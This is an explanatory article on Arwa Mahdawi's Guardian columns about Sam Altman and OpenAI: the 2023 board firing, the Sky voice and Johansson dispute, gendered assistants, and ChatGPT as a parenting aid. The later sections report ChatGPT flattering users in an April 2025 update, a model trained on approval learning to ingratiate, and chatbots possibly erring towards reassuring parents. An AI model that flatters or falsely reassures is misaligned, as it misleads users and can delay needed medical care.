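# Arwa Mahdawi's Guardian columns on Sam Altman and OpenAI

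## Mahdawi, OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

Arwa Mahdawi is a Guardian columnist who writes on politics, gender and technology. Since around the start of 2024 she has written several columns about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Her subjects have included a ChatGPT voice that many listeners likened to Scarlett Johansson's, Altman's praise of the chatbot as an aid to new parents, and the 2026 trial over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. All these columns came after Altman's firing in November 2023, which made his honesty a public question. OpenAI's board said he had not been candid with it, but he was back within a week.

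*Arwa Mahdawi*, from her publisher Hachette, describes Mahdawi as a London-born writer in New York whose weekly column covers subjects from politics to pop culture, and as the creator of Rent-A-Minority, a spoof "Uber for diversity". She also writes The Week in Patriarchy, a weekly round-up on gender and politics that had begun by December 2018, when Ghodsee (2018), in *Arwa Mahdawi's This Week in Patriarchy*, thanked her for a link. Her writing is comic and sceptical, and she usually makes her complaints through jokes. Around the turn of 2024 she wrote about users' complaints that ChatGPT had become "lazy". In September 2024, when the organisers of National Novel Writing Month were being criticised for calling opposition to AI classist and ableist, she wrote about novelists who oppose it. A press database's list of her work, *Arwa Mahdawi*, includes a June 2026 column headed "Momfluencers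 are co-parenting with AI. Is it better than a man?" Most of the columns listed are about Donald Trump, Gaza, abortion and billionaires, so AI is one interest among many. She comments on technology news and does not usually break it, so it is fair to judge her columns by whether the facts she picks are right and support her conclusions.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the charity set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the charity. Microsoft became by far the largest backer, committing about $13 billion.

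Microsoft's investment did not give it a seat on OpenAI's board. The nonprofit's board kept control of the commercial arm and could dismiss its chief executive. Its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. When the board announced Altman's firing, it described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023) reposted the announcement within hours.

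Less than two months before the firing, the Platformer journalist who wrote *OpenAI's alignment problem* had appeared on stage with Helen Toner, one of the directors, and asked whether she would really use her power under the charter to help halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence. Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre, demurred.

OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Toner, Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora). Removing Altman took a majority of four votes, so the outside directors needed one of the insiders to join them, and Sutskever did.

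### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. According to Brockman's post on X, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. The announcement was headlined "OpenAI announces leadership transition", which the Guardian's Milmo (2023) called anodyne in *Disrupted Figurehead's exit plunges AI sector into chaos*. In the harsher text below it, which Robison (2023) reported that afternoon in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, the board alleged that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. The directors added that this had hindered them in exercising their responsibilities, but gave no example.

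Brockman quit in protest the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Fortune (2023) reported that she then moved to rehire Altman. Talks over the weekend failed. Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around the same time, news broke that Altman was going to Microsoft to lead AI research. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* reports that the board was still defending itself at this point, citing Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency".

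More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Loyalty to Altman was surely one motive for the staff, and money was probably another, because employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if most of them left.

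The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but by Monday afternoon that authority had little practical force. The board could not make engineers stay, and the company's largest investor was ready to hire them. On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

OpenAI published the terms on 29 November in messages from Altman and the new chair, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted with them, stayed, and Larry Summers, the economist and former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman boasted that the company had not lost a single employee.

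### Why the board fired him

The directors did not explain their decision in detail, which led to speculation, and a popular theory was that the speed of the technology's progress had frightened them. Toner denied this in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted, writing, "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work." She said the decision was about whether the board could supervise the company. In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had complained to the board that autumn about Altman's treatment of staff.

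In March 2024, OpenAI released a summary of an investigation into the firing by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers faulted the directors for rushing, for not warning key stakeholders and for giving Altman no chance to respond.

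WilmerHale's findings were more limited than the clearance most news coverage described, although the board did declare full confidence in Altman. The firm concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which means the directors did act because they thought Altman was not candid with them. The summary includes no finding on whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a low bar because very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion.

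Another concern is that the committee running the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, and whom Altman had thanked by name for their help during the crisis. Using an outside firm with access to the documents gave some protection against a result biased in Altman's favor. Publishing the firm's report would have given more, but OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted at the time. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI #16*, goes much further and calls the investigation "mostly fake". That is hard to reconcile with the amount of material the lawyers reviewed, or with their finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately, but the complaint that OpenAI disclosed too little remains valid.

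Toner gave details in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Futurism had already mentioned the dispute over the paper when she stepped down. Taylor replied that the company was disappointed that she was revisiting these issues, and pointed to the WilmerHale review.

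The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can have no particular fear about a product and still object to being misinformed about how the company checks it. Toner says the problem was that the board could not rely on what Altman told it, and that would be reason enough for a board whose whole purpose was oversight to fire him. She was a party to the dispute and lost, but her examples are specific, and a general reference to "a breakdown in trust" does not rebut them.

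Sutskever's evidence is the most damaging to Altman. In October 2025 he testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer, had brought against OpenAI. Lawyers questioned him about a 52-page memo he had prepared for the outside directors in the autumn of 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The charge of dishonesty therefore started within the company's leadership, not with outsiders worried about AI. The obvious weakness of his evidence is that much of the material had reached him through Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. He testified that the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. WilmerHale also concluded that the process was rushed.

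The fullest account is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on 6 April 2026. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) gives its length as 16,000 words. Farrow wrote on X that the pair had interviewed more than 100 people and seen previously undisclosed internal memos (thread reproduced in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*). Some of the documents were Sutskever's, and others came from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz described the whole as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026).

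Both men now run companies that compete with Altman's, which is a reason for caution about anything they say today but a weaker reason to doubt memos they compiled while they worked for him. Amodei left almost three years before the firing, so distrust of Altman among senior colleagues was not confined to autumn 2023.

Altman answered that Friday in a blog post. He called the article "incendiary", writing hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house at 3:45 a.m., according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The Decoder reported that he also admitted to mishandling the dispute with the old board and to being "conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for himself and OpenAI. Conflict aversion is a milder fault than lying, but the two might look alike to a director, because someone who avoids conflict may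 tell each person what they want to hear. The admission does not settle which of the two the board was dealing with.

### Mahdawi on a board without women

Mahdawi seems not to have written about the firing when it happened. Searches find no column on it from November or December 2023, and her Guardian Weekly piece dated 17 November, the day the board fired Altman, was about Gaza (Mahdawi 2023, *Why is it too much to ask for Palestinians to be viewed*). She addressed the subject six months later, in her 16 May 2024 column on ChatGPT's new voice, where she remarked that OpenAI had gone for months without a woman on its board and brought up what Summers had said in 2005 about women in science.

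Neither point was new. Within a week of Altman's return, Fortune (2023) wrote that only men now led and governed the world's top AI developer. This was true of the board but overlooked Murati, who was returning as chief technology officer. Governance specialists told Fortune (2023) that the new board was underwhelming for several reasons, including its lack of diversity. OpenAI replied, in ABC 17 News' *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives*, that this board was only "initial".

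Mahdawi is right about the dates. The all-male board lasted from late November 2023 until 8 March 2024, about three and a half months. OpenAI then added three women: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. When Mahdawi's column appeared, women held three of the seven seats.

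Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their board seats after they voted to fire Altman and he won, so it would be a stretch to say that the two women were removed because they were women. But D'Angelo had voted the same way and kept his seat, and the people who settled the crisis filled both new seats with men. If Mahdawi's point is about whom a technology company turns to in an emergency, the episode supports it.

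In January 2005, as president of Harvard, Larry Summers offered a conference several explanations for the scarcity of women at the top of science and engineering. One was that aptitude might vary more among men than among women, which would put more men at both extremes, and he ranked this above discrimination. Critics often shorten this to a claim that women have less aptitude, which is blunter than what he said. His actual remarks still caused an uproar, and he apologised. Mahdawi could not have known in May 2024 that Summers would leave OpenAI's board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. Objections to his seat on the board are now out of date, though criticism of those who chose him may still apply.

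By mentioning that men ran the board in a column about a female-sounding voice, Mahdawi suggests that one led to the other. That link is weak, and the timing does not fit. OpenAI released the voice, called Sky, in September 2023, when Toner and McCauley were both directors. It demonstrated the more expressive version in May 2024, when the board had three women, with Murati presenting. The all-male board overlapped only with the months of development in between, and nothing suggests that directors had a say in how a chatbot should sound. In his message on returning, Altman assigned research to himself and Murati and products to himself and three other executives, and left governance and the review to the board. A complaint about the voice should go to the people who designed and promoted it, of whom Altman was the most visible.

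## The May 2024 column on ChatGPT's voice and the Scarlett Johansson dispute

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, pick up on a speaker's mood and sing on request. The presenters talked to it using the Sky voice, and at times it flirted with them. When one of them said he was showing people how useful it was, it replied that he was making it blush. Altman then posted one word on X, "her", the title of Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

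The Guardian published Mahdawi's column "What's up with ChatGPT's new sexy persona?" three days later, on 16 May. After describing the demonstrations and Altman's post, she objected to a female-sounding chatbot that flirted and did as it was told, though not to one that sounded like Johansson. She traced this persona back to Siri, which Apple launched in 2011, and wrote that there was "a ton of data" on female-voiced assistants but that OpenAI seemed indifferent to it. She cited Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a 2019 report from Unesco, the UN's education and culture agency.

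GPT-4o's remark about blushing is good evidence for the link to Siri. Unesco named its report *I'd Blush If I Could* after the answer Siri used to give users who called it a slut. GPT-4o used nearly the same wording, though in reply to a compliment.

Her distinction between voice and manner also holds up, since a company could evidently build a talking assistant with a woman's voice and leave out the flirting. The day after OpenAI's event, Google showed its own assistant, Project Astra, which also had a female voice. NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) described it as far less playful and more matter-of-fact than OpenAI's.

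Murati, the chief technology officer, denied that the company had built flirting into ChatGPT. She told NPR that the tone was "not preset" and depended on how the user behaved. That is partly true of any language model, but OpenAI had deliberately worked on ChatGPT's personality. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described the process in The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. She had developed the chatbot's manner with a film director OpenAI hired for the purpose. They had planned for users who asked it to be their girlfriend, and the director's answer was "consider me a cheerleader not a participant".

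Jang's account weakens the charge of indifference, since someone at OpenAI had thought about romance and decided that the chatbot should turn it down kindly. It also undercuts Murati's defence, because OpenAI can't easily say that the chatbot's tone is up to the user if it scripts how the chatbot declines a date.

### Altman's two approaches to Johansson

The column was about gender. Consent became an issue on 20 May, four days after the column appeared, when Johansson said publicly that she had turned down Altman's offer to voice ChatGPT. Mahdawi could not have known about the offer when she wrote the column. Searches found no later column of hers that discusses Johansson's complaint, so Mahdawi's views on it are unknown.

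The Effective Altruism Forum carries Johansson's full text as *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky*. She wrote that Altman approached her in September 2023, saying that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives" and that people would find her voice comforting. She declined for personal reasons. Two days before the GPT-4o demonstration, he asked her agent whether she would reconsider, but OpenAI released the product before they could talk. She was angry that her closest friends could not tell the voice from her own, and she read Altman's "her" as a hint that the likeness was intentional. Her lawyers wrote two letters asking exactly how OpenAI had made Sky. The company then withdrew the voice, "reluctantly" by her account.

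Altman replied that OpenAI had cast the actress behind Sky before anyone contacted Johansson, and that he was sorry the company had not communicated better. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), published on 19 May and expanded three days later, gives the dates. Its casting directors put out a call on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions within a week. They cut these to 14 actors, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman spoke to Johansson on 11 September about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and all five voices, including Sky, went live on 25 September. OpenAI says that Altman approached her again on 10 May 2024 and that its talks with her team about Sky began on 15 May, so the private dispute had begun the day before Mahdawi's column came out.

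If these dates are right, Sky had been in the app for almost eight months when Johansson complained, and its actress had finished recording before Altman first called Johansson. Johansson was therefore mistaken in writing as though Sky had arrived nine months after she said no, and OpenAI cannot have made the original voice to get around her refusal.

The Washington Post backed this up on 22 May. Its reporters saw casting documents and interviewed people who had taken part. The casting flyer asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging" voices, and did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. Neither OpenAI, which had supplied documents, nor the agent, who had a client to protect, is a neutral source. The recordings are better evidence. The reporters listened to parts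 of the actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's. This makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built the voice from Johansson's film audio, a theory then popular on social media.

OpenAI may still have wanted an effect like the film's. The American Prospect reported that Altman told a conference in September 2023 that *Her* had "inspired us", and "certainly more than a little bit". Reporters noticed Sky's resemblance to Johansson that same month. Murati told NPR that the film was not the basis for the technology and that she had to look up what Johansson sounded like. Both could be telling the truth, because Murati alone chose the voices and Altman, according to Jang, was on a world tour for much of the casting.

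The casting dates also have less bearing on the performance that started the dispute. OpenAI says its actors did further work for GPT-4o's new voice features. The May 2024 version of Sky therefore had the same actress as the 2023 version but a new, more expressive delivery, and the company has not said what direction she received for it.

On the evidence, OpenAI did not copy Johansson's voice, but Altman is largely to blame for the suspicion that it did. He asked her twice to voice ChatGPT, the second time only days before the launch, and then advertised the product with a post of her film's title. The post was especially careless for a chief executive whose previous board had accused him of lacking candour.

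### The voice analysis and the law

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how closely Sky resembled Johansson. The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's voice, taken from OpenAI's demonstrations, with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the other actresses' voices were. The vocal tract lengths the researchers estimated from the audio were identical for Sky and Johansson. But Sky was slightly higher in pitch, less breathy and more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*.

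The 98% score is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because it leaves 2% of the 600 actresses, or 12, with voices closer to Sky than Johansson's. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer, and no one has accused OpenAI of copying them. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". That fits the Post's account of a different actress who happens to sound like Johansson, and it explains why Johansson's friends were fooled. In June, IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reported on a further analysis that found no match.

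A company can face legal trouble for using a person's natural voice if it chose that voice as a substitute for a famous one. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told The Washington Post that Johansson might have a strong case, and compared it to Bette Midler's against Ford. After Midler declined to provide her voice for Ford's advertisements in the 1980s, the company hired an impersonator, and the appeals court sided with Midler. Ford had set out to imitate her, however, while the casting records suggest that OpenAI had not set out to imitate Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought a jury would have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. He added that OpenAI would need to explain why Altman had contacted her again two days before the launch.

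The two letters from Johansson's lawyers are the only legal steps she described, and OpenAI had already withdrawn Sky when she went public. By July, she was joking at Altman's expense, as Fortune reported in *Scarlett Johansson says Sam Altman would make good Marvel villain* (2024).

Johansson had also called for legislation. Her complaint gave the cause a famous advocate, but legal efforts were already under way. Tennessee had passed its ELVIS Act, which bans replicating artists' voices without consent, in March 2024, and voice actors had filed a class action against the text-to-speech company Lovo shortly before her statement, as Spiked's *Scarlett Johansson vs the Big Tech rip-off merchants* (2024) noted. That September, California enacted protections for performers against digital replicas through bills its legislators had introduced before the dispute.

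### "A ton of data"

Mahdawi's claim about the data covers at least two questions: whether companies have made their assistants female and submissive, and whether such assistants change how people treat women. The evidence on the first is good.

Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* says that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant all launched with female-sounding default voices. In 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, tested all four with sexual remarks and insults and found their answers evasive, subservient and sometimes apparently grateful. Alexa responded to "You're a slut" by thanking the user for the feedback. The Brookings researchers repeated the test in July 2020, after the companies had rewritten the replies. This time Siri refused to respond to the insult, and Google Assistant, which had apologised for not understanding in 2017, asked the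 user not to talk to it that way.

This history complicates the line Mahdawi drew from Siri to GPT-4o. By 2020 the industry had moved some way from the behaviour that gave the Unesco report its title, partly under pressure from critics like those she cited. OpenAI had also followed Unesco's recommendation to stop making assistants female by default, to the extent that Sky was one of five voices users could choose. But it then picked Sky for the demonstration and let it flirt. GPT-4o therefore looks more like a relapse than the latest step in a steady decline, and a relapse is arguably harder to excuse because the criticism was by then well known.

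Her sources mostly offer argument on the second question, how voice assistants affect their users. Noble said in 2018 that the assistants can "function as powerful socialization tools", teaching children in particular that women and girls are there to respond on demand. This is a plausible theory from a scholar of technology, who did not present it as an experimental result. Unesco's Saniye Gülser Corat went further in UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, stating as fact that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices". The figures UN News gives from the report are about the workforce, in which women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. They don't measure the assistants' effect on users.

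Unesco used the workforce figures to argue that the assistants were submissive because hardly any women worked on the teams. OpenAI does not fit that explanation well, since Murati had the final say over ChatGPT's voices and Jang shaped its personality. Two senior women do not make a balanced workforce, and they may have been working to the tastes of the men around them, but neither prevented the release of the flirtatious Sky voice.

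Experiments offer more direct evidence, although they too fall short of what Mahdawi needs. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points and mutual defection 30, but a player who defected against a cooperator got 100. Participants met a new partner in every round, most of them labelled as a human or a bot of a given gender. All the partners were fictional and moved at random. Participants also predicted each partner's choice, so the researchers could distinguish people who defected out of distrust from people who expected cooperation and exploited it.

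Participants cooperated with 55% of the bots labelled female and 40% of those labelled male. In 49% of defections against female-labelled partners, human or bot, participants were exploiting someone they expected to cooperate, compared with 18% for male-labelled partners. Exploitation was most common against female bots. The researchers concluded that people carry their gender biases over to AI.

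Their percentages also allow a milder reading. Across humans and bots, participants expected about 73% of female-labelled partners to cooperate, but only about 40% of male-labelled ones. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, they exploited about 28% in each group. They seem to have exploited female-labelled partners more often because they expected more of them to cooperate. That is still a stereotype, but a less hostile one than the headline result suggests.

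Bazazi and colleagues used written labels, whereas Mahmood and Huang (2023) used actual voices in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, a study with 40 participants. Each person did six shopping tasks with a mock smart speaker, whose replies an experimenter triggered from behind a partition. The voice was feminine, masculine or ambiguous. In each task the assistant misheard a word, such as taking "flour" for "flower". It then corrected the error and either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

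Men interrupted the assistant more often than women did when it made mistakes, whichever voice it used. That counts against the idea that a female voice in particular invites rudeness. Men did prefer an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one, which suggests that some men find deference more agreeable in a woman's voice. This is closer to Mahdawi's complaint, but the evidence is tentative because the study had only 40 participants, recruited around a university.

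Both experiments measured how people treat machines. To test Mahdawi's claim, researchers would have to give some people a compliant female-sounding assistant and others a different one, and observe how each group treated women. The wider literature is also unsettled. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) describes as "polarised" the conclusions of studies on what leads people to assign a gender to a device and whether gender-ambiguous voices would help. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, asked whether assistants promote bias or merely reflect it, and gave the companies' commercial reason for using female voices, that most people prefer them.

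There is plenty of data on how companies design these assistants and how people perceive them, but much less evidence that the assistants make anyone treat women worse. Mahdawi could have made her case without that claim, because advertising that presents a servile, flirtatious woman as the ideal assistant is open to objection whatever its effect on the audience.

### Flattery and "adult mode"

A year later OpenAI had a similar problem in text, without a female voice. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that they complained, and it withdrew the update within days. *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT* (Stokel-Walker, 2025), a Guardian column, compared the chatbot to a suck-up. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback in training. People tend to reward answers that please them, so training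 a model on their approval teaches it to flatter them.

This suggests a cause largely unrelated to gender for the compliance Mahdawi disliked. A company that optimises for approval may get an ingratiating product in any voice. Her objection still applies to giving that product a young woman's voice, which makes the servility look like a feminine trait.

OpenAI originally banned ChatGPT from talking about sex but has become more willing to allow it. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company had kept the chatbot "pretty restrictive" to avoid harming people with mental health problems, and that it was now ready to relax the rules (Malwarebytes, *NSFW ChatGPT?*, 2025). Adults who verified their age would be allowed to have erotic conversations, a feature that became known as "adult mode".

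This is very different from the cheerleader who would not participate. Requiring adults to opt in would address one possible complaint about the 2024 demonstration, that the flirting was unprompted. It would not address Mahdawi's objection to the compliance, since an erotic chatbot that is always willing is a clearer example of it than Sky was. The feature had not launched as of March 2026. The Guardian's story index, *Sam Altman*, lists a report from that month that OpenAI had delayed it to focus on higher-priority work.

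## The December 2025 column on Altman, parenting and trust in ChatGPT

On The Tonight Show on 8 December 2025, Jimmy Fallon asked Altman whether he used ChatGPT in raising his baby son. Garrity quotes his reply in *OpenAI CEO Says He "Couldn't Imagine" Raising His Newborn Without ChatGPT*. Altman said that he did, and that he felt "kind of bad about it", because he had a "genius-level intelligence" waiting to solve the mysteries of humanity and was asking it about a child who dropped pizza on the floor and laughed. He said he could not imagine "figuring out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT".

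Altman also said that another father had asked whether Altman's six-month-old was crawling yet. The boy wasn't, so Altman ran to the bathroom and asked ChatGPT whether he should take him to the doctor in the morning. The chatbot replied that not crawling at that age was normal, and that as chief executive of OpenAI he probably spent his time among high achievers and might not want to project that onto his child.

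Mahdawi responded in the Guardian that month with "Can you imagine raising a kid without ChatGPT? Sam Altman can't". She complained that the interview let a powerful man do his own publicity, and that he was recommending to parents a product he had said people should not trust very much. She also argued that technology executives who urge people to have children leave out some of the people who do the work.

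Mahdawi's headline is close to what Altman said, but not every reply to him was as accurate. Cabral (2025) based the column *Sam Altman says parenting without AI is impossible* on the word "impossible", which does not appear in the exchange that Garrity quotes. Altman had conceded the opposite, telling Fallon, "Clearly people did it for a long time, no problem." This contradicts the idea that he thinks parents need ChatGPT, but Mahdawi's objections would apply even if he had only called the chatbot handy.

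The complaint about publicity is fair but a little unsurprising, since guests usually go on late-night television to promote something. It carries more weight because Altman has repeatedly promoted ChatGPT to parents. He did so on OpenAI's podcast six months before the Fallon interview, and again on X in the summer of 2026, when he suggested connecting family calendars to ChatGPT and having it make a daily podcast about the children for the drive to school. Van Leuven (2026), in *Sam Altman says a ‘cool use case’ for ChatGPT*, reported that one of the milder replies called replacing human connection the worst possible use of AI.

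Van Leuven also gave figures for the money involved. Allison Stern, who founded a venture capital firm focused on mothers, estimates that mothers in the United States spend roughly $2.4 trillion a year as consumers, and one market analysis puts the value of AI for childcare and parenting at almost $42 billion by 2035. Stern has a stake in that market and such long-range forecasts are imprecise, but companies clearly have a commercial reason to attract parents. Altman may be entirely sincere about his son and ChatGPT, but the anecdote would still work as an advertisement.

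### "The tech that you don't trust that much"

Mahdawi's main evidence was a remark Altman made in June 2025 on the first episode of OpenAI's own podcast. He told the host, Andrew Mayne, that people had a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT. He found this interesting because AI hallucinates, meaning it presents false statements as fact. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said, as quoted in NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much*.

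NDTV reported the remark alongside Altman's thoughts on advertising. He contrasted ChatGPT with web search and social media, where users can tell that someone is making money from them. He was open to ads outside the chatbot's answers, but said that changing the answers for whoever paid most would be a "trust destroying moment". In the same conversation, he was warning users about errors and describing their trust as an asset that OpenAI could lose.

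Altman explained that trust more fully in October 2025 in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He said users had consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from a big technology company, even when its errors were a worse problem. He attributed this to incentives. Google, he argued, can sell an advertisement above its search results only because the results are not the best answer, whereas ChatGPT's users pay for something that is "at least trying to give you the best answer".

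This explains why people might think ChatGPT is on their side, but not why they should think it is right. A devoted grandmother is on the parents' side too, and can still be wrong about a rash. Good intentions are little help to a father asking whether his son needs a doctor if the answer he gets is wrong.

The argument from incentives has also weakened since Mahdawi wrote. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that in January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for free users and subscribers to its $8-a-month Go plan. The ads were to appear below the answers, which is consistent with the condition Altman had set. But free users are not paying for the best answer, and OpenAI now also has an incentive to please advertisers.

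*OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* (Freedman, 2025) shows that Altman praised ChatGPT as a parenting aid in the same podcast episode in which he gave his June warning. He said he had used it "constantly" in the first weeks after his son's birth and didn't know how he would have managed without it, though people clearly had for a long time. He already held both views in June, so his December comments were not a reversal. The views are compatible because a sensible person can consult a fallible source all day and check the answers that matter.

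The problem is the example Altman chose for television. Podcast listeners heard the praise and the warning together, but the exchange with Fallon, as Garrity quotes it, contains no warning. In its main anecdote, a frightened parent asks a medical question and the chatbot settles it. People do not usually treat a technology they distrust that way. Mahdawi has a good case that Altman was careless with a large audience, but a weaker case that he contradicted himself.

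### Chatbots as advisers to parents

The crawling story is poor evidence that ChatGPT is reliable. The answer was sound, since many healthy babies do not crawl at six months, but it was also the answer Altman was hoping for. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for flattering its users, and an accurate chatbot and a flattering one would both have told him to relax. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test cases where the baby did have a problem and count how often the chatbot told the parents to see a doctor.

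Searches found no test of that kind from 2025 or 2026 on questions about infant development, so any estimate of the risk is uncertain. Altman's remark to Cowen that errors used to be a bigger problem is plausible, but he gave no figures. Greater accuracy may also have a drawback, because people probably check a source less often once it is usually right.

Experts tend to urge caution. Nicholas Jacobson, a biomedical data scientist at Dartmouth College, has argued from expertise rather than measurement that users poorly understand the tools' limits. According to C4TBH's summary of his view, the answers can sound confident while being generic, contradictory or subtly biased, which matters little when planning a holiday but far more when judging a child's health.

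There is more evidence about use. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI baby boom is here* describes new parents as increasingly turning to AI with childcare questions, and cites a figure of 52.7% from a 2024 study of parents' use. An OpenAI survey that Goldman mentions found that three in five Americans had recently used AI for questions about health or healthcare. That survey covered far more than parenting, and OpenAI benefits from the impression that such use is widespread.

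Neither figure measures trust, since a parent can ask ChatGPT about a fever and still ring the surgery. Searches turned up no recent survey of how much parents believe chatbots, so Altman is the main source on this point. He presumably sees OpenAI's research on its users. Mahdawi rightly took his podcast remark as an admission, but saying that customers trust OpenAI more than they trust Google is also a boast, and partly marketing.

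The best case for Altman is that parents often need to know at once whether something is normal, at night, when the paediatrician's office is closed and they are too exhausted to think. Motherly's *Sam Altman panicked about a baby milestone on live TV* sympathised with him on these grounds. Hearing "You're doing fine" can help a lot at that moment. Without a chatbot, these parents would often search the web and frighten themselves, and a chatbot could well be better than that without being anywhere near as good as a doctor.

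This is persuasive for pizza and for most questions about milestones, but less so for symptoms, because false reassurance can delay treatment, while a false alarm only wastes a morning at the clinic. A chatbot for parents should therefore err towards sending them to a doctor. But if people like a chatbot for its calming answers, its maker has some incentive to let it err towards reassurance.

Altman's remarks about children's own use of ChatGPT are harder to defend than anything he told Fallon. On the podcast, Mayne described a parent who was bored with talking about Thomas the Tank Engine and had ChatGPT's voice mode do it instead. Altman replied that kids love voice mode. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’*, by an editor who is also a father, pointed out that OpenAI's own guidelines say ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and that children who want to talk about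 Thomas are usually younger than that.

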